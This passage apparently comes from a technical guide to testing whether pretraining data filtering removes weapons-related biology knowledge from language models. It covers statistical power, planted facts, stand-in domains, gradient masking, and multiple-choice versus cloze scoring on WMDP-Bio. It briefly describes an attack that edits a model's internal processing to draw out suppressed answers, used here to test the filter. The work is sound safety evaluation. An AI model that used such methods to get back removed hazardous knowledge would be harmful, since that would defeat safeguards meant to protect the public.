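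The simplest way to measure noise is to train two or more unfiltered models with different seeds and compare them as if one were filtered. Any gap between them is noise, and the comparison also gives a value of d for Singh's formula. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model to see what result the method gives when there is no real difference.

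Small models take little enough compute to train several times, and this may be the best remedy near the floor, where much of the noise comes from guesses that vary from one model to the next. If the guesses are independent, training four baselines and four filtered models cuts the smallest difference the test can detect from about 5 points to about 2.4. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two versions of a web dataset, which was enough to tell the two apart. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, and every run on the better dataset beat every run on the other.

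More seeds don't remove the noise from the choice of questions. Ten pairs of models might all show the same drop on WMDP-Bio partly because its questions happen to suit the filter. Wang points out that this doesn't matter if the tester cares only about those questions, but a developer testing for hazardous knowledge cares about the whole subject.

Reporting more decimal places doesn't help. A score of 25.53% is no more informative than 25.5% when the standard error is 1.2 points. Rerunning the same test on the same model doesn't help either if the scoring involves no randomness, because the model gives the same answers every time. The repeated scores would have a spread of zero, which could easily be mistaken for high precision.

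### Reporting a flat result

Sometimes the filtered model scores about the same as the baseline despite all this. Similar scores are not enough to conclude that the filter had no effect, because a test with too little power can produce them even when the filter works. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call inferring "no effect" from such a result one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

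They recommend equivalence testing. The researcher first decides on the smallest difference that would matter in practice, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions, the data show that any effect is too small to matter. If it extends beyond the limit and also includes zero, the result is inconclusive. (The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

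Suppose two filters each lower WMDP-Bio accuracy by half a point:

- **A baseline at 50%.** The filtered model scores 49.5%, and the 90% interval runs from a rise of 2.8 points to a drop of 3.8. The baseline had 25 points to lose, so the test rules out the removal of more than about 15% of its margin. This is good evidence that the filter doesn't work well on a model of this size.
- **A baseline at 26%.** The filtered model scores 25.5%, and the interval runs from a rise of 2.4 points to a drop of 3.4. The test rules out drops larger than 3.4 points, but the baseline's measured margin was only one point. Even a perfect filter would probably have produced a result like this.

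A fair report of the second case might read: "Accuracy was 26.0% without the filter and 25.5% with it. The data exclude a drop of more than 3.4 points, but the baseline was too close to chance for this test to detect even complete removal." Reporting "no effect" would be wrong because the test had no power to detect one.

The limit should come from the decision the tester faces. A developer might decide, for example, to abandon any filter that removes less than a quarter of the margin. The tester should set the limit before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find one that the results satisfy. If nobody set a limit in advance, the tester can still report the smallest effect that the data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports this for each of its null results, along with the effect it had 80% power to detect. The paper calls these figures exclusion bounds,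 not proof of equivalence, and describes one result as inconclusive because its bound is too wide.

The same standard applies to the retain domain, where the developer hopes for a flat result. Chen and colleagues report no significant drop in general knowledge, but that alone doesn't show that the filter left it intact. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. If the two models disagree about as often as is typical, it takes about 2,200 questions to show that compression changed MMLU accuracy by less than 2 points, and about 8,700 to show that it changed by less than 1 point. These figures assume that the true difference is zero. If the filter does slight damage, the tester needs more questions to show that the damage is within the margin.

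## Giving the unfiltered model something to lose

On WMDP-Bio, an unfiltered model has to score about 35% before the test can reliably detect a filter that removes half of the model's margin above chance. Small models trained on ordinary web text usually score well below that. A tester can raise the baseline by training a bigger model, adding more science to the training text, filtering out an easier subject, or planting invented facts in the text often enough that the model learns them. Training a bigger model changes the original problem least but is by far the most expensive option. Applying results from the cheaper designs to hazardous knowledge requires an argument that they carry over.

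### Training a bigger model for longer

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were web text, and the last 50 billion were more carefully chosen text used in a final phase called annealing. The team trained until the unfiltered baseline passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, without trying to match the best models of that size, and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments.

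One run took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations, or about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. A $476,000 compute contract covered all the pretraining runs. At $4 per chip-hour, a single run costs about $63,000, and a comparison needs at least two. Training four baselines and four filtered models, which can roughly halve the smallest detectable drop, would cost about $500,000.

The filters have up to two stages. The first is a keyword blocklist. To build it, the team had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on weapons-related biology, then kept 6,178 terms that were disproportionately common in those papers compared with papers on general biology. The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. On a labelled test set, it flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. In the second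 stage, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checks the flagged documents and clears those it classifies as harmless.

The strong filter skips the review and drops everything the blocklist flags. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in annealing. The weak filter does the same in the main phase but adds the review in annealing, where it dropped 4.96%. Even with both the blocklist and the review running throughout, filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training one model.

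Like Chen and colleagues, the team gave every model the same amount of training, which it did by repeating a little of the remaining text. During annealing, the weak filter also replaced the dropped documents with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text similar.

Longer training is a poor substitute for a larger model, since it barely helped the 70-million-parameter model with its rare biographies.

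A tester without this kind of budget can start from the models O'Brien and colleagues released, which include copies saved just before annealing. To test a filter on annealing data, the tester could take the copy trained on strongly filtered text and run only the last 50 billion tokens. That would take about 1,400 chip-hours, or $6,000 per run at the same price. The tester would first have to check that unfiltered annealing text alone raises the score above the floor. Starting from the unfiltered copy would be a mistake, because that model has already learned from the text the filter is supposed to remove. Rathi and Radford found that starting to filter 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective.

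Model size matters in the same way for protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences and could help someone design a dangerous virus. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, then tested how well the models could rank the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Filtering significantly reduced the correlation with laboratory measurements only in the two largest models, by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. Among the unfiltered models, the correlation was 0.196 higher at the largest size than at the smallest, so the small models had much less ability to lose.

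The same pattern held within each of the two largest models, where filtering tended to do the most damage on the virus families whose sequences the baseline predicted best. Retroviruses accounted for most of the damage. The 3-billion-parameter model's correlation on proteins from the influenza family fell by only 0.018. A tester who looked only at influenza might conclude that the filter had failed, but would first need to know how well the baseline did on that family.

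### Enriching the training text

A developer who can't afford a larger model can make the relevant facts more common in the training text. This adds little or nothing to the cost of training, so it is usually the first thing to try.

O'Brien and colleagues used enrichment as well as size. Half of their annealing text was ordinary web pages, 23% was academic papers, 7% was Wikipedia, and most of the rest was instructions and questions with answers. They included more science than the developers of OLMo 2 used at the same stage, and they say they chose the mixture partly to raise the baseline's WMDP-Bio score. The questions and answers helped prevent a false floor by making the models familiar with the kind of task in the test.

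Rathi and Radford enriched all of pretraining by switching from ordinary web pages to educational ones. Their classifier labelled 18% of documents in the educational collection, FineWeb-Edu, as medical.

One weakness of enrichment is that the added text may be unusually easy to filter. The labelled examples that O'Brien and colleagues used to build their filter were almost all scientific papers. They worried that the classifier would miss the same knowledge in other kinds of writing, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams and trained the classifier on those too. If a tester enriches the text with papers and the filter was built from papers, the result may be little evidence of how well the filter works on forum posts or lecture transcripts.

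The tester should also add the extra text before running the filter. The threshold relation from Gu and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much to add. With their measured exponent, a model a tenth the size needs each fact to be about 14 times as common (10^1.152 ≈ 14). To predict the behaviour of a 7-billion-parameter model using a 700-million-parameter one, a tester could include each forget-domain document 14 times, preferably in different words, and then filter the result. Any text that the filter misses would also be about 14 times as common, so the small model would have roughly the same opportunity to learn from it as the large one.

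This extrapolates from invented biographies, and repeating the text soon becomes impractical. If the forget domain makes up 1% of the original text, including it 14 times raises its share to about 12%. A model 100 times smaller than the target would need about 200 copies, which would make the forget domain two thirds of its training text. It would then be hard to tell from that model whether the filter damages anything else.

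### Removing a stand-in domain

If the hazardous subject is too rare for a small model to learn, the tester can remove a more common one. Rathi and Radford removed medicine and tried to preserve biology, which resembles the real task of removing dangerous biology while keeping useful biology. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, physiology, virology and immunology, but excludes psychology, epidemiology and childcare, among other subjects.

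The study compared dropping whole documents with two ways of filtering single tokens. Masking lets the model read a medical token as context but doesn't train it to predict that token. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Only half the tokens in the documents the classifier labelled as medical were medical, so dropping whole documents discards a lot of non-medical text.

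The multiple-choice fine-tuning that guarded against a false floor used 122,000 examples from other tests. It raised the 1.8-billion-parameter models' accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind from 23% to 66%.

The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, while the baseline did substantially better. MedMCQA uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE has clinical questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Filtering did not noticeably reduce scores in science outside biology and medicine, or in non-science subjects. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

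The models also generated free-form answers to health questions, which another language model graded. Token filtering made correct answers ten times rarer according to the paper's text, and up to twenty times rarer according to a figure caption. One filtered model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. Dropping whole documents had a weaker effect.

Tests of medical knowledge therefore give a clear result at 1.8 billion parameters. The team trained models of that size on eight H200 chips, a small fraction of what O'Brien and colleagues used. That is still fairly large for a routine test, and Rathi and Radford call for new tests that give a signal at smaller sizes.

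Shilov and colleagues worked with much smaller models and relied on text loss. In one experiment, they removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on 1.2 billion tokens of simple stories in English and Spanish. Because they knew the language of every story, they could let a chosen share of the Spanish through the filter. Even a small share made the model noticeably better at predicting Spanish. An experiment like this can measure how much labelling errors matter, which is difficult when nobody knows the true labels.

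Their other experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. A weak filter dropped only articles labelled as biology. A strict one also dropped medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The strict filter raised text loss on biology further, which suggests that the model had been learning some biology from those neighbouring articles. It also did more damage to the neighbouring subjects. A developer filtering out weapons knowledge faces a similar trade-off between removing more of that knowledge and preserving related subjects.

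### How selective gradient masking works

Shilov and colleagues used these experiments mainly to compare filtering with their own method, selective gradient masking, which keeps the unwanted text in the training data. In the Wikipedia model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology, so that they could delete that part later. (Heads and hidden units are components that process the text.) Training then depends on the label:

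- **Text labelled as biology** changes only the reserved parameters. The program calculates an adjustment for every parameter, as usual, and sets all the others to zero.
- **Text confidently labelled as something else** trains the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- **Unlabelled text** trains the whole network in the normal way.

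When training ends, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method should tolerate labelling errors better than a filter does, because once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in the forget domain, unlabelled text from that domain mostly changes them too. The team confirmed this in the bilingual model by measuring which parameters the unlabelled Spanish stories would change.

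In the Wikipedia experiment, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did at equal performance on general topics. Masking needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. A single run also produces two models, one before the deletion and one after, so a second run isn't needed. But the model before deletion has had unusual training, so it isn't a proper unfiltered baseline for testing a filter.

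### Planting invented facts

A positive control is a laboratory sample known to contain whatever the test is supposed to detect, so a negative result means something is wrong with the test. For data filtering, a tester can create a positive control by planting invented facts in the training text of one model and leaving them out of an otherwise identical model. The second model shows what a perfect filter would achieve. If both models score about the same on questions about the invented facts, those questions can't be used to tell whether a real filter has removed similar facts.

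Invented facts are useful because the tester knows exactly how often they appear in the training data. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that this is hard to estimate for real facts in a modern training set, even with access to all the text. It uses invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The model trains on varied sentences that state each fact, and the test questions use formats that it never trained on.

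*Hubble* is a good template for the experimental design. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each planted item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Without randomisation, a model might do better on the frequent items simply because they were easier. The team also removed ordinary documents that matched the planted text, and trained a matching model without the insertions. The copies made up 0.08% of the smaller, 100-billion-token training set, and the team found no loss of general ability. When they inserted the same material into 500 billion tokens, models memorised less of it. A tester should therefore report how often a fact appears per billion tokens as well as the number of copies.

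A model might memorise the wording of a planted document without learning the fact. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model, addresses this with 15 documents about each of 100 fictional events. Some documents were repeated 10, 100 or 1,000 times in the training text and others were held back, so that the model could be tested on what it knew about an event beyond the exact text it had trained on. *FictionalQA* (2025) provides ready-made material of this kind, with realistic web documents about invented events and questions to go with them.

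Planted facts must also appear often enough for a small model to learn them, and planting fewer facts can help by letting each one be repeated more often. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture with 1.28 million biographies, and it learned almost none of them. When they kept only a quarter of the biographies and repeated those more often, the model got 23.5% of the original set right, close to the maximum of 25%. Keeping 56% raised the score to 39.8%, but at 62.5% each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

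They also tried restating facts compactly. They continued training an existing 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that included real Wikipedia biographies, and added one-line records of each person's name, birth date and occupation while keeping the total share of biographical text the same. When the records amounted to 10% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned 20 times as many. Compact records are less suitable for testing the filter itself, because a list of names and dates looks nothing like the documents a filter has to find.

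A useful set of planted facts needn't take up much of the training text. The 70-million-parameter model in the earlier experiments reached 40% accuracy when 320,000 biographies made up 40% of its training text. Each biography was about 100 tokens long and appeared roughly 400 times in 32 billion tokens. Repeating 1,000 biographies that often would take 40 million tokens, or about 0.13% of the text. Because the model would also have more web text to learn than in the original mixture, about 0.2% is a safer estimate.

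A tester can also vary the number of copies to imitate a filter that misses a known share of the text. Shilov and colleagues did something similar when they trained ordinary models on increasing amounts of Spanish and plotted the resulting text loss, which let them convert any other model's loss into an equivalent amount of Spanish text. In one masking run, the labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, but the final model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens. A curve like this makes a score much easier to interpret than a difference in loss alone.

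Planted facts test the measurement, but their main weakness is that they don't test whether the filter can recognise hazardous text. Having the filter find the planted documents would not fix this, because a keyword list would catch "Axzazari". Invented facts are also isolated from the rest of the training data, whereas a model might infer some hazardous knowledge from ordinary biology. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless documents that pass a filter.

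The invented subject is safer if it is far from the subject of the real test. O'Brien and colleagues trained some filtered models on deliberately false documents about dangerous biology, expecting this to suppress the real knowledge, but the models' scores on tests of that knowledge often rose. They suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models find shortcuts in the multiple-choice questions. Invented facts in the same field could raise scores in the same way and make the results harder to interpret.

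### How well the results apply to real hazards

The stand-in domains are far more common in their training text than hazardous knowledge is likely to be. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work. The figures below mix tokens and documents, so the comparison is rough.

| Subject to remove | Training text | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Bilingual stories | About 60% of tokens |
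| Medicine | FineWeb-Edu | 18% of documents |
| Biology | English Wikipedia | 3.7% of tokens |
| Weapons-related biology | General web text | 0.94% of documents |

The last figure comes from the least aggressive filter O'Brien and colleagues tried, which dropped a flagged document only if the classifier scored it above 0.5. That figure still covers the relatively mild knowledge in WMDP, and actual weapons knowledge is presumably rarer.

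Hazardous knowledge is also harder to label. Software can tell Spanish from English almost perfectly, and Wikipedia articles already have topic labels. But useful and dangerous virology can appear in the same paper, sometimes in the same paragraph, and experts may disagree about which is which. Medicine is closer to hazardous knowledge in this respect, since most documents in FineWeb-Edu contain at least a few medical tokens. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins, which are a real hazard domain, but a public database already labels which proteins come from viruses.

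These experiments have another advantage in that the filter and the test match unusually well. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in their medical tests. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from a collection that includes papers that the WMDP-Bio questions are based on. This is a sensible way to find out whether filtering can work at all. But a developer has to remove knowledge that an attacker might want, whether or not a test covers it, and a good score on a matching test doesn't show that the filter removes the rest.

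A failure on a stand-in subject is therefore more informative than a success. If a filter can't remove a common, well-labelled subject from a model that clearly learned it, we have little reason to expect it to remove a rare and poorly defined one. A success shows only that the filter works under favourable conditions.

Comparisons between methods probably carry over from a proxy subject to hazardous knowledge better than the size of an effect does. If token filtering preserves more biology than document filtering when the target is medicine, it may well do the same when the target is hazardous virology, because both subjects appear in documents full of useful science. There is much less reason to expect the same percentage drop in knowledge. The comparison could change if the hazardous text is too rare or subtle for a token classifier to label accurately.

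The designs work well together. A tester could remove medicine from a small enriched model's training text and plant a few invented facts in the same text, at almost no extra cost. If the model learns the planted facts but filtering medicine has no measurable effect, the tester knows the test can at least detect facts that appear that often, and can look more closely at the filter and the medical questions. The table matches designs to budgets, and any prices assume $4 per chip-hour.

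| Budget | Question | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Can a new test detect filtering that is known to work? | Compare the released baseline and filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues | Covers only their filters and one model size |
| Two small runs | Can the test detect missing facts of a known frequency? | Plant invented facts in one model and leave them out of the other | Doesn't show whether a filter can find hazardous text |
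| Several small runs, on about two chips | Which filter is better, and how much do labelling errors matter? | Remove a common subject and measure text loss | The subject is broader and easier to label than a real hazard |
| Runs at about 1.8 billion parameters, on eight chips | Does filtering lower exam scores while preserving a neighbouring subject? | Remove medicine from educational web text | Medicine is much more common than hazardous knowledge |
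| About $6,000 per run | Does a filter work on the final phase of training? | Continue from a released, strongly filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model | Doesn't test the filter on the main phase, and the baseline may stay near the floor |
| About $63,000 per run, with at least two runs | Does a filter keep out knowledge related to biological weapons? | Train 6.9-billion-parameter models on text enriched with science and test them on WMDP-Bio | Tests milder knowledge than the real hazard, and larger models may learn from text the filter missed |

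## Probing for knowledge: multiple choice, cloze scoring and text loss

With any test design, the result depends on how the tester measures what the two models know. Multiple-choice accuracy is the coarsest measure, because each question is scored only as right or wrong. Text loss is far more sensitive and can differ between two models that both score at chance on an exam. But it also reflects vocabulary and writing style, so changes in it are harder to interpret.

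### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

A model that knows nothing about a subject can still score well above 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test if the options give away the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Many correct answers are longer than the wrong ones, perhaps because a true statement needs more qualification than an invented one.

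They also gave three large open models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct option 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, since its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, about 32% of the test. If their correct answers had been independent, they would have overlapped on only about 180 questions, so the models were probably relying on similar clues. One of the 405 asks what an enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate, and the correct option is the longest and most detailed of the four. O'Brien and colleagues set these 405 shortcut questions aside and used the other 868 for their main multiple-choice results.

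| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Even the strongly filtered model scored 49% on the shortcut questions, almost twice the 25% expected from guessing. If it had no relevant knowledge, got that 49% from clues, and guessed on the other 868 questions, it would score about 33% on the full test. For a model that can use such clues, the floor on WMDP-Bio is therefore closer to 33% than to 25%.

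The strong filter lowered accuracy on the full test by 12.9 points, which is 46% of the baseline's margin above a 25% floor but nearly two thirds of its margin above a 33% floor. The higher figure may overstate the filter's effect, because some of the 49% could come from knowledge that the filter missed.

Shortcut questions partly test knowledge. The strong filter lowered accuracy on them by 24 points and on the others by 8.5. If option length were the only clue, removing virology from the training data should have made little difference. A model that knows some virology can often pick out the one true statement among four, even without seeing the question. Leaving these questions out is still reasonable, because a tester can't tell how much of the score comes from knowledge and how much from the way the options are written.

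The remaining questions also contain clues. Llama 3.3 answered about 696 questions correctly from the options alone. Subtracting the 405 leaves 291 correct answers among the other 868 questions, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives about 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo 2. The strongly filtered model scored only 34.7% on these questions when shown them in full, about the same as Llama 3.3 scored from the options alone.

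A tester can run the same check on their own small models without further training. If the unfiltered model scores as well without the questions as with them, its accuracy is poor evidence of what it knows. Its score on the options alone is then a better estimate of the floor than 25%.

### Separating knowledge from exam technique

A filter can also lower scores by making a model worse at multiple-choice exams. Biology quizzes often contain blocklisted terms, so the filtered model may see fewer multiple-choice questions in training. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set, after removing any that their blocklist flagged. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered model from 33.87% to 35.83%. The gap stayed just under 10 points,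 so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain it.

Both models gained only about 2 points, probably because they had already trained on billions of tokens of instructions and exam-style questions during annealing. A model without that preparation may gain much more, as Rathi and Radford's models did when they rose from 23% to 66%. The extra training also lowered MMLU scores by 2 to 3 points and raised scores on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, by 8 to 10 points. A tester should therefore give both models the same format training and compare them with each other, not with their own earlier scores.

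An open-book exam is another useful control. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of papers about weapons-related biology. In the open-book version, the tested model can read the relevant abstract before answering. The unfiltered and filtered models both did well, so the filtered models could follow a biology question and choose the right letter when given the facts. If a small model fails the open-book version, a closed-book exam is unlikely to reveal what knowledge it has.

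Claude was also instructed not to make the correct answer the longest. This is a sensible precaution, but if Claude followed it too consistently, being the longest would become a sign that an option is wrong.

Test-taking strategies can probably raise scores a great deal without any new knowledge. In one attack, O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to a model's internal processing that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied those changes during the test. The attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when the test was multiple choice, but not when it used cloze scoring. Thirty-two questions could hardly have taught the models virology, and the researchers suspect that the models instead picked up general strategies for answering multiple-choice questions.

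### Cloze scoring

Cloze scoring hides the options and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each answer. For an answer of n tokens, O'Brien and colleagues used

score = [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)] / n,

where each probability takes into account the question and the tokens before it.

Dividing by n keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they are short. Suppose each token of a three-token answer has a probability of 0.2, and each token of a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.4. The short answer's total probability is 0.008, about 76 times the long answer's, even though each of its tokens is less probable. Averaging per token gives the long answer the higher score.

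Some questions, such as those with "Both A and C" as a possible answer, don't work without visible options. The team used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 of these and scored only the other 1,076 questions. Because the options never appear together, the model can't rule any out by comparison or pick the longest. Wording can still affect the result. For example, a long answer that ends in a stock phrase gets a high average because its last few tokens are easy to predict.

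The table shows the results for four combinations of filters. "Review" refers to the classifier's check of the documents that the blocklist flags.

| Main phase | Annealing | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Cloze (1,076 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only (the strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist and review (the weak filter) | 33.99% | 26.77% |
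| Blocklist and review | Blocklist and review | 35.25% | 25.74% |
| Blocklist and review | Blocklist only | 36.75% | 25.19% |

(Some of these multiple-choice scores differ from the ones above because O'Brien and colleagues report slightly different figures for the same models in different parts of the paper. The differences are under a point, less than the sampling error of about 1.6 points.)

On multiple choice, the strong filter reduced the margin above chance from the baseline's 17.97 points to 10.37, a loss of 42%. On cloze, it reduced the margin from 11.34 points to slightly below zero, so it appears to have removed all the tested knowledge. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. Assuming independent errors, the 95% interval for the share removed is about 22% to 63% on multiple choice and starts at about 82% on cloze.

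### Which format to believe

The multiple-choice result probably understates the filter's effect because it is calculated from a floor of 25%. Llama 3.3 scored about 33.5% on the same questions when given only the answer options. With that as the floor, the 7.6-point drop would be 80% of the baseline's margin above it, and most of the disagreement with the cloze result would disappear. A floor of 33.5% may be too high, because Llama 3.3 is much larger than the filtered model and has more biology knowledge, but even a floor of 30% would raise the share removed to 59%.

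A cloze score at chance doesn't prove that the model knows nothing either. O'Brien and colleagues also tested several released models, and all of them did much worse on cloze than on multiple choice:

| Model | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Cloze (1,076 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.6% | 46.3% |

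Gemma 3 4B beats the unfiltered baseline by 9 points on multiple choice but not at all on cloze. It may just be better at multiple-choice tests, but it may also have learned things that cloze scoring doesn't detect. A model that has learned a fact can still give a low probability to the question writer's wording, because it gives more probability to a different phrasing. Multiple choice avoids this problem by showing the model the options.

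The two sets of questions also differ. The cloze set leaves out only 197 questions, so it must include at least 208 of the 405 shortcut questions. Ideally, a tester would score both formats on the same questions.

The cloze result is probably closer to the truth about this filter. The multiple-choice format has known shortcuts that could explain much of the filtered model's remaining margin, and the attack on its internal processing suggests that such shortcuts matter. Still, the filtered model showed no knowledge when it had to rely on the question alone and a little when it could compare the options, so it would be too strong to conclude that the filter removed all the knowledge.

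The choice of format can also change which method looks better. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, but filtering did slightly better on cloze. The four filters in the first cloze table also rank in almost opposite orders on the two formats. The weak filter has the lowest multiple-choice score and the highest cloze score. The differences among the four filters are small enough to be noise, so neither format gives much reason to prefer one of them.

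Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored around chance on medical exams under both multiple-choice and cloze scoring, and the baseline did better under both. Agreement between the two formats is stronger evidence of a real loss of knowledge than either result alone. The cloze scores came from models with no multiple-choice fine-tuning, so a tester who uses cloze scoring can skip that step.

Cloze scoring is usually the better starting point for a small model, but its lower baseline leaves less room to measure a drop. With independent scores, the 1,076 cloze questions can reliably detect a drop of about 5.2 points, which is 46% of the 6.9-billion-parameter baseline's margin over chance. The 868 multiple-choice questions can reliably detect a drop of about 5.8 points, which is only 32% of the baseline's larger margin on that format.

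### Answer likelihood

Both formats lose information when they turn probabilities into right and wrong answers. Suppose the unfiltered model gives the correct answer 20% of the probability among the four options, and the most probable wrong answer 30%. For the filtered model, the shares are 5% and 40%. Both models get the question wrong, so accuracy doesn't change, even though the correct answer's share fell by three quarters.

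Answer likelihood keeps this information. The tester averages the correct answer's cloze score over all the questions, whether or not that answer outscored the other options. Cloze scoring already produces these numbers, so the measure requires no extra model runs. It can detect partial knowledge below the accuracy floor, such as when a model has learned enough to rule out two wrong options but still ranks the third above the correct answer.

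The likelihood of the correct answer can also fall for reasons unrelated to the fact being tested. A model that has seen less biology text gives lower probabilities to biological terms in general, including those in the wrong answers. Suppose filtering lowers the correct answer's score from −2.0 to −3.0 and the average score of the wrong answers from −2.5 to −3.5. The correct answer still scores 0.5 higher than the wrong answers' average. A tester should therefore report the difference between the correct and wrong answers' scores alongside the likelihood of the correct answer.

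A few questions can also dominate the average, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. Reporting the median as well makes this easy to spot. Even a continuous measure may not detect any knowledge. The loss on invented biographies stayed near the guessing level in models below the threshold, so measuring likelihood doesn't help when a model never began to learn the tested facts.

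### Text loss

Text loss doesn't need questions at all. The tester takes a set of documents that neither model trained on and calculates

text loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token N)] / N,

where N is the number of tokens and each probability depends on the text so far. Researchers often convert this to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, meaning that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

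Text loss can change when accuracy doesn't because it reflects every small improvement in prediction. A model might learn that a drug's name often follows "treated with" long before it can answer an exam question about the drug. Text loss also averages over far more predictions. Shilov and colleagues set aside 5,000 Wikipedia articles per topic for testing, which gives a million predictions even at 200 tokens per article, compared with 1,273 answers on WMDP-Bio. Tokens in the same article are related, so these aren't a million independent observations, but the average is still much less noisy than an exam score.

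The content of the test documents matters a lot. Rathi and Radford used PubMed articles for medicine, bioRxiv papers for biology, and papers from arXiv and PhilPapers for everything else. They had Claude Sonnet 4 remove documents in the wrong category, then removed individual tokens that didn't belong to the subject. Without that second step, much of the loss on a medical article would come from ordinary English, which both models can predict, and the filter's effect would look smaller.

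A loss figure means little unless the reader knows what text it was measured on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase, so the figures don't indicate how well the models predict medical articles.

Loss per token also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. In an experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the same stories took up 466 million tokens in English and 718 million in Spanish, because the tokenizer came from a model trained mostly on English. Loss per token is therefore not comparable between the two languages. Comparing two models on the same text with the same tokenizer avoids both problems.

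The size of a change in loss is also hard to interpret. Shilov and colleagues point out that reducing the loss from 10 to 9 takes much less data and compute than reducing it from 3 to 2. A filter that raises the loss by one point may therefore have undone a lot of learning or very little, depending on the baseline loss.

### When high text loss doesn't mean ignorance

Filtering affects text loss almost directly. This is clearest with masking, which stops the model from training to predict medical tokens, because text loss on medical articles measures how well the model predicts those tokens. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this gives masking an advantage on the measure. They describe text loss partly as a sanity check on the filter, and used exam questions and free-form answers on their largest models as a fairer test.

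A model can also have a high loss because it avoids certain words. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make this point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, which discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity. They argue that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. That model would have a very high loss on any text containing the letter, however much it knew.

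Something similar can happen by accident in a model that has never trained on a subject, or that has had part of its network deleted. Suppose a model gives the word "virus" a probability of one in a billion wherever it appears. With natural logarithms, each occurrence adds 20.7 to the total loss. If the model learned only how common the word is, say one token in a thousand, each occurrence would add 6.9. A model that understood the passage might give the word a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.7. Of the 20-point gap between the first model and the last, 13.8 comes from giving the word too low a probability everywhere, and 6.2 comes from failing to understand where it belongs.

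Shilov and colleagues correct for this with a step called logit calibration. After training, they add one adjustable number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which raises or lowers that token's probability everywhere. They then tune these numbers to minimise

forget-domain loss + 100 × retain-domain loss.

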